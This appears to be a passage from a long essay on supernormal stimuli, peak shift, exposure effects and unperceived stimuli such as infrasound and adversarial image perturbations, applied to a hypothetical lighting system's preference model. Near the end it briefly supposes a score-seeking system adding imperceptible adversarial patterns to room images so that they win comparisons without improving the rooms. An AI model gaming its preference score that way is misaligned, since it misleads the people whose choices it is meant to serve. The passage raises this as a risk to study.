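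Tinbergen extended the test in 1947 with cardboard heads whose patches differed in colour and position. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen decided that the chicks had lost interest in the red patch because he had shown it too often. Talpa's *The red spot* quotes a 2009 news report by John Whitfield on what Tinbergen did next. He compared red and black again, showing each equally often, and the chicks pecked more at red. He used this result to calculate a correction and applied it to the earlier data. At first he said so, but he had stopped mentioning it by the time of his 1951 and 1953 books.

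The original data sheets survived at Leiden University, where the biologist Carel ten Cate compared them with the published accounts. Students on one of his courses suggested repeating the experiment, according to a blog post by his former doctoral student Machteld (2013). In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the cardboard heads. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, red was not the favourite. When they showed all the patches equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's guess was therefore right, although he had never run the full experiment he later described. The results also show that a measured preference can change with how often the experimenter presents each option.

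The supernormal stimulus came from later work that Tinbergen published with the biologist Albert Perdeck in 1950. They changed one part of the model at a time and found that chicks responded more to a long, narrow bill than to a normal one. The most effective object was a thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull but drew about a quarter more pecks than an accurate model of the head.

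Researchers are still unsure why chicks prefer the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this on a closely related gull and found little support for it. The suggestion also doesn't explain the white rings, or why chicks of several species whose parents have no red patch also peck more at exaggerated models. Ross-Smith found some evidence that chicks prefer the rod because it resembles food. When given a choice of things to eat, they favoured items that were red, thin or striped with white. But her experiments couldn't rule out the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's proposal that the preference is simply an accident of the chick's nervous system.

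Earlier studies cited by Ross-Smith found that a chick's responses to the separate parts of a model roughly add up to its response to the whole. The lighting system's score works the same way. If redness, thinness and contrast each add to the chick's response, a headless object with extreme amounts of all three can draw a stronger response than a real gull.

A stimulus can draw a stronger response than the natural one without being much exaggerated. Adult Arctic terns have a plain red bill in the breeding season and a black-tipped one in winter, but in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964), chicks pecked more at a model with a black tip than at a plain red one.

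Experiments with eggs gave similar results. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen, painted about 200 fake eggs with various patterns, made others in odd shapes and sizes, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, colour and spots made little difference, but shape and size mattered a lot. The gulls showed little interest in square eggs, but did everything they could to get a big one with rounded corners back into the nest. Psychologist Deirdre Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* describes a more extreme case, in which birds that lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots.

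A bird that prefers bigger eggs may do well as long as all the eggs it can choose from are real. Natural selection did not favor an upper limit on this preference because no bird of the species ever laid a giant egg. The bird still prefers the bigger egg outside the natural range, but natural selection never acted on such choices, so the preference may not benefit the bird there.

### Why the strongest response can fall beyond the reward

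Psychologists can produce a similar effect within an animal's lifetime. In 1959 Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a small disc lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres. Some of them then learned that a longer wavelength, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group, gave no food. Hanson then showed the birds a range of wavelengths without giving food and counted their pecks.

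Pigeons that were rewarded for pecking at a 550 nm light, and never trained with an unrewarded colour, pecked most at 550 nm. Pigeons also trained with an unrewarded colour of slightly longer wavelength pecked most at about 540 nm, which had never earned them food. Psychologists call this movement of the strongest response away from the unrewarded colour and past the rewarded one *peak shift*.

Kenneth Spence had proposed a possible explanation in 1937. In his account, reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weakens for stimuli further from it. Non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the difference between the two. The table uses invented bell-shaped curves of equal width for these tendencies. The curve for responding has a height of 100 and is centred at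 550, and the curve for holding back has a height of 60 and is centred at 560.

| Wavelength (nanometres) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 530 | 41 | 8 | 33 |
| 540 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 570 | 41 | 48 | −7 |

The difference is larger at 540 than at 550 because the two curves have different slopes near 550. The tendency to respond peaks at 550, where its curve is almost flat, so a small step to the left reduces it very little. The curve for the tendency to hold back is still steep there, so the same step reduces that tendency a good deal. With these curves, the difference is largest at about 544. Any smooth pair of curves gives a shift in this direction, provided that the tendency to hold back is still rising at the rewarded stimulus.

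Spence's theory correctly predicts the direction in which the peak shifts, but not its height. Subtraction should make the new peak lower than that of pigeons trained without an unrewarded colour, but Hanson's pigeons pecked more at the colour they now preferred than the comparison group did at 550 nm.

In the table, the response also falls again further out, to 33 at 530 and 12 at 520. Unlike the pigeons' response, the lighting system's linear score for plan C kept growing with ultraviolet contrast. Ross-Smith describes animals' preferences for exaggerated stimuli as directional but not necessarily open-ended. How far a preference extends may depend on the kind of feature. In a 2003 review of a century of such experiments, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist concluded that responses usually peak along dimensions such as wavelength, but often keep rising well past the training level along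 dimensions of intensity, such as loudness or brightness. Ultraviolet contrast seems closer to an intensity than to a wavelength.

Ghirlanda and Enquist also argued that peak shift and supernormal stimuli are essentially the same phenomenon, with evolution supplying the training for the gull chicks. Others place them on a continuum, according to how much the response depends on an individual's experience. One difference is that peak shift can only exaggerate or adjust a trait the animal already knows, so it can't explain a preference for an entirely new one.

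### Preferences for traits a species lacks

An animal may have a preference that never shows because nothing in its surroundings triggers it. In 1998 Nancy Burley and Richard Symanski looked for such a *hidden preference* in zebra finches and long-tailed finches, two Australian grassfinches that have no crests. They fitted males with artificial crests of coloured feathers and let females choose which males to spend time near. Females of both species favoured males with white crests over males with red, green or no crests.

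If any novelty had attracted the females, the red and green crests should have worked too. Instead, both species discriminated among the new traits, and in the same way. Ross-Smith cites a similar result for the least auklet, a small seabird whose males have no crests. Females preferred males to which experimenters had added them. In this case, however, the related crested and whiskered auklets do have crests, so the preference might be older than the species.

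The best-known argument that a preference can evolve before the trait it favors comes from frogs. The male túngara frog of Central America makes a whine and can add one or more short, low notes called chucks. Females choose a call with chucks over a plain whine about 84% of the time. Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand added túngara chucks to the calls of a related species, the Colorado dwarf frog, whose males make no chucks. Female dwarf frogs preferred the altered calls. Ross-Smith reports that males of about 40 other species in the group don't make chucks either. The simplest account is that the preference came first and the túngara male later evolved a sound that exploited it. Alternatively, an ancestor may have made chucks and its descendants lost them, leaving the dwarf frogs' preference as a remnant, but this requires many more evolutionary changes.

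Logan James, a biologist who has studied the frogs' preferences, told Petrova (2026), in *Global experiment supports Darwin's century-old hunch about auditory aesthetics*, that frog-eating bats and blood-sucking flies share the female frogs' preference for complex calls, the ones with chucks. Mates, predators and parasites each seek something different from the same sound, so a listener's preference for a call does not show what the listener gains from it.

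### By-products and signs of quality

A very small neural network can develop a hidden preference. In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak simulated females as artificial neural networks, each with a grid of light-sensitive cells, a layer of intermediate units and one output. Through random changes and selection, the networks evolved to respond to the image of a long-tailed male of their own species and to reject other images. Enquist and Arak then tested the networks on new images. Some of these, including males with exaggerated tails, drew a stronger response than the male the networks had evolved to recognise. When the males' appearance could also evolve, it shifted towards forms that drew stronger responses.

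A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a tail appears as a row of dark cells, four for a male of the right species and two for a male of another. A network could count the cells and subtract 3, scoring the right male 1 and the wrong male −1. It would then score a tail of eight cells 5, even though no such tail was present during selection. A network that responded only to exactly four cells would make the same choices between the original males, but it would need extra connections to penalise longer tails. In Armstrong's terms, both rules extend the old preference, and the network's structure favours the first. Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks this simple may be poor models of real nervous systems, which could well have the extra connections.

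Another explanation is that the preference already served a different purpose. Red and orange often indicate carotenoids, pigments that many animals need for their health but must get from food. Ross-Smith cites work on several kinds of fish in which females prefer red mates whether or not the males of their species are naturally red. A taste for red that helped their ancestors find food would explain this without any history of red males.

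The main rival to both accounts is that such preferences track quality. Because carotenoids come from food, only a healthy, well-fed animal can display many of them, so a chooser that favours bright colour will tend to get a better mate. Ross-Smith cites evidence that the gull's red patch works this way. When researchers gave female lesser black-backed gulls extra carotenoids, both their colouring and the quality of their eggs improved. When experimenters altered the size of a yellow-legged gull's patch, its partner changed how much effort it put into raising chicks.

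Experimenters can separate a sign from the quality it normally indicates. In 1982 Malte Andersson cut the very long tails of some male widowbirds in Kenya and glued the pieces onto the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails then attracted more nesting females. The added length was unrelated to the males' health, so the females were responding to the tail itself. This result is compatible with the quality account, because a preference that evolved to track health would also respond to a convincing fake. The preference for white crests is harder for that account to explain, since grassfinches had no crests from which to learn or evolve a connection with health. The account could still apply if females use a more general sign, such as clean white feathers.

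Whether there is reason to act on a preference depends on which explanation applies. A taste that tracks quality gives the chooser a reason to follow it, as long as the link holds. A glued-on tail breaks the link, much as a preference model's score can stop matching what people want when a system searches far outside the training data. A taste that is a by-product may provide no such reason. The red rod will never feed the chick, so a chick that could reflect should want to stop pecking at it.

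But an accidental origin does not discredit every preference. If someone enjoys a white crest or a piece of music for how it looks or sounds, that enjoyment may be reason enough to keep the preference, even after they learn that it arose by accident. The chick's case is different because pecking is for getting food. A preference for the appearance of an ultraviolet pattern would have to be judged by whether people still wanted the pattern in their rooms after learning why they liked it, which experiments on gulls or finches cannot show.

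### Frogs, birds and people choosing the same calls

If some preferences come from features that many nervous systems share, one species' choices might help predict another's. Darwin thought that some animals have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as people. In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online game with 4,196 people. In each trial, players heard two sounds from the same species and picked the one they liked more. The 110 pairs came from 16 species of frogs, birds, insects and mammals. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred, and how strongly.

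People agreed with the animals slightly more often than chance would predict, and more often when the animals' own preference was stronger.

| Pairs included | How often people chose the animals' favourite |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0% |
| Animals preferred one sound by at least 2 to 1 | 56.4% |
| Animals preferred one sound by at least 3 to 1 | 59.5% |

The result for all pairs was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the other two results were clearer. People also decided 51 milliseconds faster, on average, when they chose the animals' favourite.

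In the Bradley–Terry formula, 56.4% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.26, compared with 0.69 for a 2-to-1 preference in the animals and about 1.66 for the túngara frogs' preference for chucks. The human agreement is therefore weak, but people also made the same choice only 63% of the time when the game repeated a pair. If every person leaned equally strongly on every pair, they chose the sound they generally liked better about 75% of the time, so even perfect knowledge of their tastes could not have predicted much more than three quarters of their choices.

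Agreement between people and animals was clearest for added trills, clicks and chucks, for lower-pitched frog calls, and for a cricket's older chirp over its recently evolved purr. They disagreed about zebra finch songs, where people preferred the songs of males raised without a tutor, while female finches preferred those of males that had learned from an adult. The females' preference seems to depend on knowledge of what a good song of their species sounds like, which human listeners lack.

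No single acoustic property explained the choices of both people and animals. People tended to prefer lower-pitched sounds across the whole set, but the animals did not. The agreement about frog calls of different pitch, which rests on only three pairs, may therefore partly reflect a general human taste that those particular frogs happen to share. James and colleagues also expected birdwatchers and expert musicians to differ from other people in how much they agreed with the animals, but found no clear difference. The only personal trait that predicted agreement was time spent listening to music.

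The study described in *Which Mating Call to Choose?*, a University of Texas at Austin press release, seems to concern calls that people could already hear, though most people would find them unfamiliar. The release's headline mentions bats, which might suggest that the researchers lowered ultrasonic calls into the range of human hearing, but none of the 16 species is a bat, and the main text of the scientific article mentions no such shifting. One species, the singing mouse, makes ultrasonic calls, but it also makes loud songs that people can hear.

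Many birds see ultraviolet light, so engineers working on the lighting system could let birds choose between rooms and treat their choices as evidence about what people would like if they could see the pattern. Even if the result for sounds carried over to sight, a 2-to-1 preference among the birds would only move the prediction for people from 50% to about 56%. The zebra finches also show that the prediction can be in the wrong direction. Engineers could reasonably use such evidence to decide which patterns to test first, but not to set u.

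### Exaggerated faces and foods

Artists seem to exaggerate some features that people find attractive. In 2006 Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza measured 776 painted portraits from across the history of art and compared them with photographs of people of similar age and sex. The painted faces had larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips. Art students also enlarged their eyes and lips when they drew themselves, both with and without a mirror. The study measured what artists produce, so it doesn't show that viewers prefer the exaggerated faces. Painters may have been following a convention or flattering their patrons.

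In 1994, David Perrett and colleagues blended photographs of many women into an average face, and blended the faces that people had rated most attractive into another. Viewers preferred the attractive blend. The team then made a third face that differed from the average in the same ways as the attractive blend, but by 50% more. Viewers liked this face better still, and the result held for both British and Japanese raters.

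This is much the same kind of extrapolation that a linear preference model performs, and here it worked over a short distance. The researchers found a direction in people's ratings of ordinary faces, and people approved of faces a little further along it than the ones used to find it. A face at 10 on the same line would presumably look grotesque, but the ratings of ordinary faces alone would not show where approval stops.

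Whether such a preference counts as supernormal depends on the definition. *Task Switching Differentially Perturbs Neural Geometry* (Hari, 2023), a poster abstract from a Caltech research retreat, states that there is not yet conclusive evidence that humans choose supernormal stimuli. (The printed title concerns brain activity and does not match the abstract, so the retreat's programme may have combined two posters.) The abstract focuses on cases where people prefer an exaggerated option that may be worse for them than the natural one. Perrett's faces do not meet that standard because nobody showed that choosing them was a mistake.

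The abstract also proposes a mechanism for peak shift in people. Telling similar options apart takes effort, so a person trying to use less attention may favour an option that is easy to distinguish from the bad ones, even if a less extreme option is better. For example, someone who can't easily tell a good lamp from a mediocre one might choose a very bright lamp because it is clearly not mediocre. The Caltech group tested the idea with stimuli that varied in warmth and competence, qualities by which people often judge one another, but the abstract doesn't include the results.

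Barrett makes a broader claim, that supernormal stimuli drive obesity, addiction to television and even war. Sweet drinks and French fries seem to exaggerate features that once indicated scarce nutrients. In a 2019 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a clinic and ate as much as they liked from two diets, each for two weeks. On the diet of highly processed food, they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained weight, yet they rated the two diets about equally pleasant. The trial shows that processed food can lead people to overeat, but not that they preferred it to the less processed food. They may have eaten more of it because they ate it faster.

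### Novelty and repeated exposure

Exaggeration starts from a feature that people already respond to, but Berlyne's theory that people like moderate arousal best would also cover features they have never responded to before. He attributed this preference to two brain systems, one that produces pleasure and another that produces discomfort once arousal is stronger. Pleasure minus discomfort rises and then falls as novelty increases, forming an inverted U. Spence used a similar subtraction, with wavelength in place of novelty.

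A series of experiments that Colin Martindale and colleagues reported in 1990 provides evidence against the theory. How meaningful people found a picture explained their liking for it better than its complexity did. Even where average ratings form an inverted U, the curve may describe hardly anyone. In 2016 Yağmur Güçlütürk and colleagues asked people to rate computer-generated patterns and found that the average hid two groups, one that liked simple patterns and one that liked complex ones. If one group rates simple, medium and complex patterns at 6, 5 and 1, and another rates them at 1, 5 and 6, the averages are 3.5, 5 and 3.5. Medium patterns have the highest average although neither group likes them best. A lighting system that estimated a single u from everyone's reactions to a new pattern could make the same mistake.

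Reactions to something new also change as it becomes familiar. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, characters resembling Chinese writing and photographs of strangers, some of them once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to those they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein combined more than 200 experiments on this *mere exposure effect* in 1989 and found a modest but reliable increase in liking. Some of those experiments used exposures too brief for people to notice, but the effect also occurs when people notice the stimuli. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues fitted curves to the results of 81 articles and found that liking generally rises at first and then falls with further exposure.

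Liking can rise and fall with repeated exposure, which makes it harder to infer a preference from someone's first reaction. Ten Cate's gull chicks lost interest in the red patch when they saw it more often than the others, while Zajonc's participants came to like what they saw more often. A visitor's opinion of an ultraviolet pattern might also differ between the first, tenth and hundredth visits to the gallery. If the engineers used the tenth opinion, part of the weight they found would come from their decision to show that pattern ten times, and they could have raised a different pattern's rating by showing it repeatedly instead.

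## Experiments with stimuli outside the human senses or below awareness

Goggles make the ultraviolet patterns visible to visitors in the gallery, but people who use the lighting system's rooms have no goggles, so any effect of a pattern on their choices would have to occur without their knowing. Researchers have looked for such effects by playing sounds too high or too low to hear, flashing shapes too briefly to recognise, and altering photographs too slightly to notice.

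### Ultrasound in gamelan music

Oohashi, Nishina and colleagues (2000) made the best-known claim that inaudible sound changes people's experience of music, in *Inaudible High-Frequency Sounds Affect Brain Activity*. They recorded a Balinese gamelan, an orchestra of mostly bronze percussion, whose sound often extends beyond 50 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of vibrations a second). They filtered the recording into an audible part and an ultrasonic part, and played each through separate amplifiers and loudspeakers. When the ultrasonic part played alone, blindfolded listeners couldn't tell it from silence.

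Electrodes on the scalp measured the alpha rhythm, a pattern of brain activity common in people who are relaxed but awake. In 11 listeners, the rhythm was stronger when the 200-second piece included the ultrasound. A second experiment, in which neither the 17 listeners nor the experimenters knew which version was playing, found the same effect in the second half of the piece. Over the whole piece, the differences between conditions were not significant (p = 0.26, where p is the chance of differences at least this large if the sounds had no effect). Brain scans also showed more blood flow in the brain stem and left thalamus with the ultrasound, but that comparison included only six people. Ultrasound without the audible music had no measurable effect.

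Another 26 people rated both versions on ten scales. They found the full version softer, more reverberant, better balanced, richer in nuance and more comfortable to the ears. But their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on the scale from "dislike" to "like". The study is therefore better evidence that ultrasound in gamelan music increases listeners' comfort than that it increases their liking for the music.

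Earlier studies had found that listeners noticed no difference. Oohashi and colleagues attributed this to the short clips, usually under 20 seconds, since the alpha rhythm took tens of seconds to build up and to fade. When they used short clips themselves, they also found no difference in the ratings. Their explanation is reasonable, and if it is right, longer listening should bring the effect back.

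Takasao, Okanemasa and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel Physiological Responses to the Hypersonic Effect*, played twenty men ten minutes of rainforest sound with and without ultrasound. The men's alpha rhythm did not differ significantly overall between the two conditions (p = 0.074), but it did in one of the three five-minute periods, after correction for testing all three. None of 20 ratings differed significantly. Average liking was 4.25 out of 5 without ultrasound and 4.15 with it.

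Takasao and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from one research group and that independent replication is limited. In a later finding from that group, reported in Fukushima, Yagi and colleagues' *Frequencies of Inaudible High-Frequency Sounds Differentially Affect Brain Activity* (2014), ultrasound above about 32 kHz strengthened the alpha rhythm, while lower ultrasound could weaken it. If that is right, a recording could show no effect because the two cancel out, which makes a null result harder to interpret.

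### How equipment can make ultrasound audible

An ideal loudspeaker moves in exact proportion to the electrical signal. Real ones depart from this slightly, and the simplest departure adds a small amount of the signal's square. If the signal contains two tones, the square contains their product, and

2 cos(a) cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

so tones at 30 and 33 kHz also produce faint tones at 3 and 63 kHz. Nobody can hear 63 kHz, but human ears are especially sensitive around 3 kHz. Engineers call this *intermodulation distortion*. A listener who hears it is responding to an ordinary audible sound that the equipment has added.

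*Detection threshold for tones above 22 kHz* (Kiryu and Ashihara, 2001) tested whether listeners could tell if a complex tone included ultrasound. All of them could when a single loudspeaker played the tone, but none could when it was divided among six loudspeakers so that its components had less opportunity to mix.

The distortion that ultrasound causes in loudspeakers depends on the ultrasound's level. *Is High-Frequency Intermodulation Distortion a Significant Factor in High-Resolution Audio?* (2019) measured this distortion in three high-quality loudspeakers playing ultrasound above 80 decibels (dB). It was just audible when nothing else was playing. Music recordings usually contain much weaker ultrasound, so the study concludes that the distortion matters for some laboratory hearing tests but not for playing current recordings.

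Oohashi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using separate loudspeakers, but their filters may have let a little audible sound through. They note that a cutoff below 26 kHz leaves some sound under 20 kHz in the ultrasonic part, and their second experiment used a cutoff of 22 kHz. With the slope they report, that filter would weaken a 20 kHz tone by only about 11 dB, so switching on the ultrasound could have slightly strengthened the highest sounds that some young people can hear.

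Such a leak doesn't obviously explain why the music became more comfortable. Lineton, Al Balushi and colleagues write in *Sensory unpleasantness of very-high frequency sound and audible ultrasound* that listeners have rated very high sounds they can hear as more unpleasant than lower ones. If that trend continued past the limit of hearing, ultrasound would make music less pleasant, the opposite of what Oohashi and colleagues reported.

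### Whether listeners can tell the difference

High-resolution audio formats can store frequencies above a compact disc's limit of about 22 kHz, so many experiments have tested whether listeners can tell the two apart. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments in which guessing would be right half the time. Listeners were right in 6,736 of 12,645 trials, or 53.3%.

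The results behind that small advantage vary widely between studies. In E. Brad Meyer and David Moran's well-known 2007 experiment, listeners gave 276 right answers in 554 trials, almost exactly half, though some of the "high-resolution" discs may have contained little ultrasound. For *Perceptual Discrimination of Very High Frequency Components in Musical Sound* (2004), Hamasaki and colleagues made new recordings with a special microphone to ensure that they contained ultrasound. They concluded that some listeners "might be able to" hear a difference, but by Reiss's count only 51.1% of the answers were right. Listeners did better in studies that first trained them and gave them examples, with about 60% of answers right according to Scientific American's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)*.

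High-resolution formats differ from compact discs in ways other than ultrasound, such as recording loudness in finer steps, so these results may not show that people can sense ultrasound. One experiment in the analysis changed only the size of these steps and found 60.3% correct answers, so ultrasound can't have caused that result. Studies that changed only the range of frequencies averaged 52.5% correct (95% confidence interval 50.8% to 54.3%). Even in those studies, the filter that removes ultrasound may slightly blur the timing of audible sounds.

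Reiss also found signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished, but the evidence for this was weaker when he analysed trained and untrained listeners separately. No team had copied another team's design.

Telling two recordings apart is also different from preferring one. In one experiment, 3 of 16 listeners picked the wrong recording so consistently that chance was unlikely to explain it. They may have heard a real difference but confused which recording was which. Others may hear the difference and prefer the ordinary version. For a preference model, the 52.5% would at most show that listeners notice a difference, not whether that difference should have a positive or negative weight.

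### Infrasound and mood

Infrasound is sound below 20 hertz (Hz, vibrations a second). Ventilation, traffic and wind turbines produce it. People can hear it if it is loud enough, so its effects depend on both pitch and loudness.

In Scatterty, VonStein and colleagues' *Infrasound exposure is linked to aversive responding* (2026), 36 students listened to about five minutes of calming or unsettling music. For half of them, hidden loudspeakers added an 18 Hz infrasound tone at 75–78 dB for 4 minutes and 40 seconds. Afterwards, the students did no better than chance at saying whether the infrasound had been on.

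Students exposed to the infrasound nevertheless rated the music as sadder and reported more irritability and less interest. Infrasound accounted for about 25% of the variation in the sadness ratings, 10% in irritability and 12% in lack of interest. The exposed students also had more cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in their saliva. The reported effect size (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.39) means that if we paired each exposed student with each unexposed one, the exposed student would have the higher cortisol level in about 70% of pairs.

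These findings are tentative until someone replicates them. The students rated 46 items, so if the researchers tested each one separately, about two would reach significance by chance. The result for irritability barely reached significance (p = 0.049), while the result for sadness was much stronger (p = 0.002). With so few people, only large measured effects can reach significance, so the true effects are probably smaller than the reported ones.

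The students may also have been closer to hearing the tone than their answers suggest. The average person needs roughly 80 dB to hear an 18 Hz tone, only a little more than the experiment used. Each student answered the question about infrasound once, and about two thirds of them would have had to be right for the group's result to differ clearly from chance. The test could easily have missed a faint sensation that a few people noticed.

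Studies of wind turbine infrasound have mostly found no effect. In *Does Stochastic and Modulated Wind Turbine Infrasound Affect Human Mental Performance*, Małecki, Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues (2023) exposed 129 students to turbine infrasound, artificial low-frequency noise or background noise, and their scores on an attention test did not differ significantly. In a longer experiment the same year, Nathaniel Marshall and colleagues had 37 noise-sensitive adults spend 72 hours at a time in a sleep laboratory. Simulated turbine infrasound at about 90 dB had no clear effect on their sleep, mood or bodily measures compared with a silent control.

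The review *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* (2025) describes research on people who blame turbines for headaches and poor sleep. These people were no more sensitive to infrasound than others, and infrasound did not affect annoyance, heart rate or skin conductance. An earlier review, *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound* (2021), reports that infrasound has caused nausea and dizziness in laboratories, but only at higher levels than turbines produce.

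These findings don't necessarily contradict the 2026 experiment. Much turbine infrasound is far below 18 Hz. The ear is much less sensitive at those frequencies, so 90 dB there may be further from audible than 75 dB at 18 Hz. Infrasound might affect mood when it is just below the threshold of hearing but not when it is far below it. Testing this would require playing a single tone at different volumes to many more than 36 people.

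Rodney Schmaltz, one of the researchers on the 2026 study, thinks infrasound may help explain why old buildings feel haunted. Landymore (2026) reports in *Scientists Say They've Figured Out What Causes "Ghosts"* that Schmaltz had previously found that visitors walked through a haunted-house attraction faster when infrasound was playing. He suggests that people feel some bodily discomfort and attribute it to whatever explanation is at hand. Similarly, the infrasound could have affected the students' sadness ratings by causing a feeling that they attributed to the music.

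Such misattribution is a serious problem for someone training a preference model. Suppose old fans produce infrasound, and rooms with old fans also tend to have brown walls. Judges who feel uneasy in these rooms may choose others and say they dislike brown. A model without infrasound measurements would learn to give rooms with brown walls lower scores, while a model with them might identify infrasound as the real cause, even though every judge would deny it.

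### Shapes shown too briefly to recognise

A vibration might act on the body directly, but a flashed picture can only influence people through vision. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc showed 24 people ten irregular octagons, five times each, for one millisecond each time. They then showed each octagon beside a new one for a full second, and asked people which they liked better and which they had seen before. People picked the old octagon as familiar 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time.

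A 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry formula. A preference model trained with data on which shapes people had been shown earlier would learn to score those shapes higher, although the experimenters had chosen them arbitrarily.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found that exposure to pictures increased liking more when people had not consciously perceived them. In a direct test in 1992, Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino found that 5-millisecond exposures increased liking more than 500-millisecond ones. One explanation is that people find a familiar picture easier to process and mistake this ease for liking, unless they realize it comes from having seen the picture before.

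But a person who fails to recognise a shape later may still have seen it at the time. Sandra de Zilva and colleagues (2013) used a method that hides a picture from awareness for longer by showing it to one eye while showing bright, changing patterns to the other. They checked on every trial whether the person had seen anything. Exposure increased liking only for pictures people had been aware of. Some of the earlier effects may therefore have come from glimpses people had forgotten, and it remains uncertain whether exposure without any awareness can create a liking.

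Researchers also dispute whether the effect is specific to liking. George Mandler and colleagues found in 1987 that people picked the old shape more often whether they were asked which was brighter or which was darker. If that result holds, exposure would make people more likely to choose a shape in answer to almost any question. John Seamon and colleagues could not reproduce this in 1998. In their experiments, people liked the old shapes more but judged them neither brighter nor darker.

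### Photographs altered to fool machines

Researchers can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing a photograph's pixels in a calculated pattern. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such patterns also affect people. They designed the changes to fool several classifiers at once, then showed people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to cut short further processing. People chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

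People made more mistakes when the pattern pushed the classifiers towards the wrong label. The same pattern turned upside down disturbed the picture just as much but caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither of the two labels offered matched the picture, and people chose the one the pattern favoured somewhat more than half the time.

Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. For example, they might alter one copy of a vase photograph so that a classifier labeled it a cat, alter another so that it was labeled a truck, and ask people which copy looked more like a cat. Both copies still looked like a vase, but participants chose the "cat" copy slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. Because both copies had been altered, a general dislike of damaged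 pictures can't explain the result.

The effect is small, but unlike the results with brief flashes, it is difficult to dismiss as a failure of attention. It also shows that a feature engineers found by studying machines can influence people who cannot point to it in the picture. However, participants judged resemblance, and someone who finds one vase very slightly more cat-like has no obvious reason to want it more.

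A similar pattern might shift answers to "Which room do you prefer?", though neither experiment tested this. If a pattern did shift answers, a system that searched for high scores could add it to its pictures of rooms and win more comparisons without improving the rooms.

### Unperceived and unreported features

When people say they don't notice a feature, it may have no effect on them, or it may affect them in a way they can't trace. The rule that unperceived features get no weight has different consequences in each case.

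If an ultraviolet pattern has no effect on anyone in a room, a system can ignore it without harming them. Someone might still object that unseen beauty matters, or that the pattern would matter to an idealised perceiver, but experiments on choice can't support or refute either objection.

A system that gave infrasound no weight could choose a slightly cheaper fan that hums at 18 Hz, since nobody would report hearing it. If the 2026 results hold up, the fan would make people in the room more irritable. They already want to avoid that, so the system should count the irritability as it counts burnt skin or faded curtains.

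Engineers could test which situation applies by asking people to compare rooms that differ only in the feature. An even split would not rule out an influence, because people who spend a minute in each room might choose evenly between fans that would affect their mood differently over an afternoon. Engineers would also have to measure sleep, stress and mood over realistic periods.

Not every influence on choice should be treated as a preference. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% of the shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and when asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

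A model that recorded position would predict these choices well, but it would be absurd to conclude that shoppers want stockings from the right-hand end of a table, or to put everything there for their benefit. In Xing's model, such an effect belongs in the habit term, η, rather than in the difference in value. The formula alone cannot separate the two, but engineers can do so here because moving the stockings changes the choices without changing the stockings.

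It also helps to ask what people would want if they knew about the influence. Someone who learned that a fan had been making them irritable would probably want a different fan. Someone who learned that ultrasound made gamelan music more comfortable might reasonably keep the extra loudspeaker, despite not hearing it. The shoppers would have no reason to keep favouring the right-hand pair. Liking for a flashed octagon is harder to classify, because the person may enjoy looking at it and not care how the enjoyment began.

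## People who gain a new perception

Someone who learns that an ultraviolet pattern has been affecting them still doesn't know what it looks like. An idealised perceiver would know, and the engineers would like to ask them which room is better. No such person exists, but surgery and engineering have given some people a perception they lacked, and researchers have recorded how those people reacted.

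To set a weight for ultraviolet contrast, the engineers would need to know whether people with the new perception can tell patterns apart, whether they like what they see, and whether they still like it once it is familiar. Most research has focused on the first question.

| New perception | Can people tell stimuli apart? | Do they like what they perceive? | Does the liking last? |
|---|---|---|---|
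| A colour outside the natural range, made with lasers | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Infrared light, seen through contact lenses | Yes, for strong flashes and simple shapes | Not reported for people | Not reported |
| Sight, restored after early blindness | Colours well, faces and objects often poorly | Described in case histories, and measured for faces | About a year in two cases |
| Music, heard through a cochlear implant | Rhythm well, tunes poorly | Rated, often lower than before deafness | Ratings rose over 12 weeks of training |
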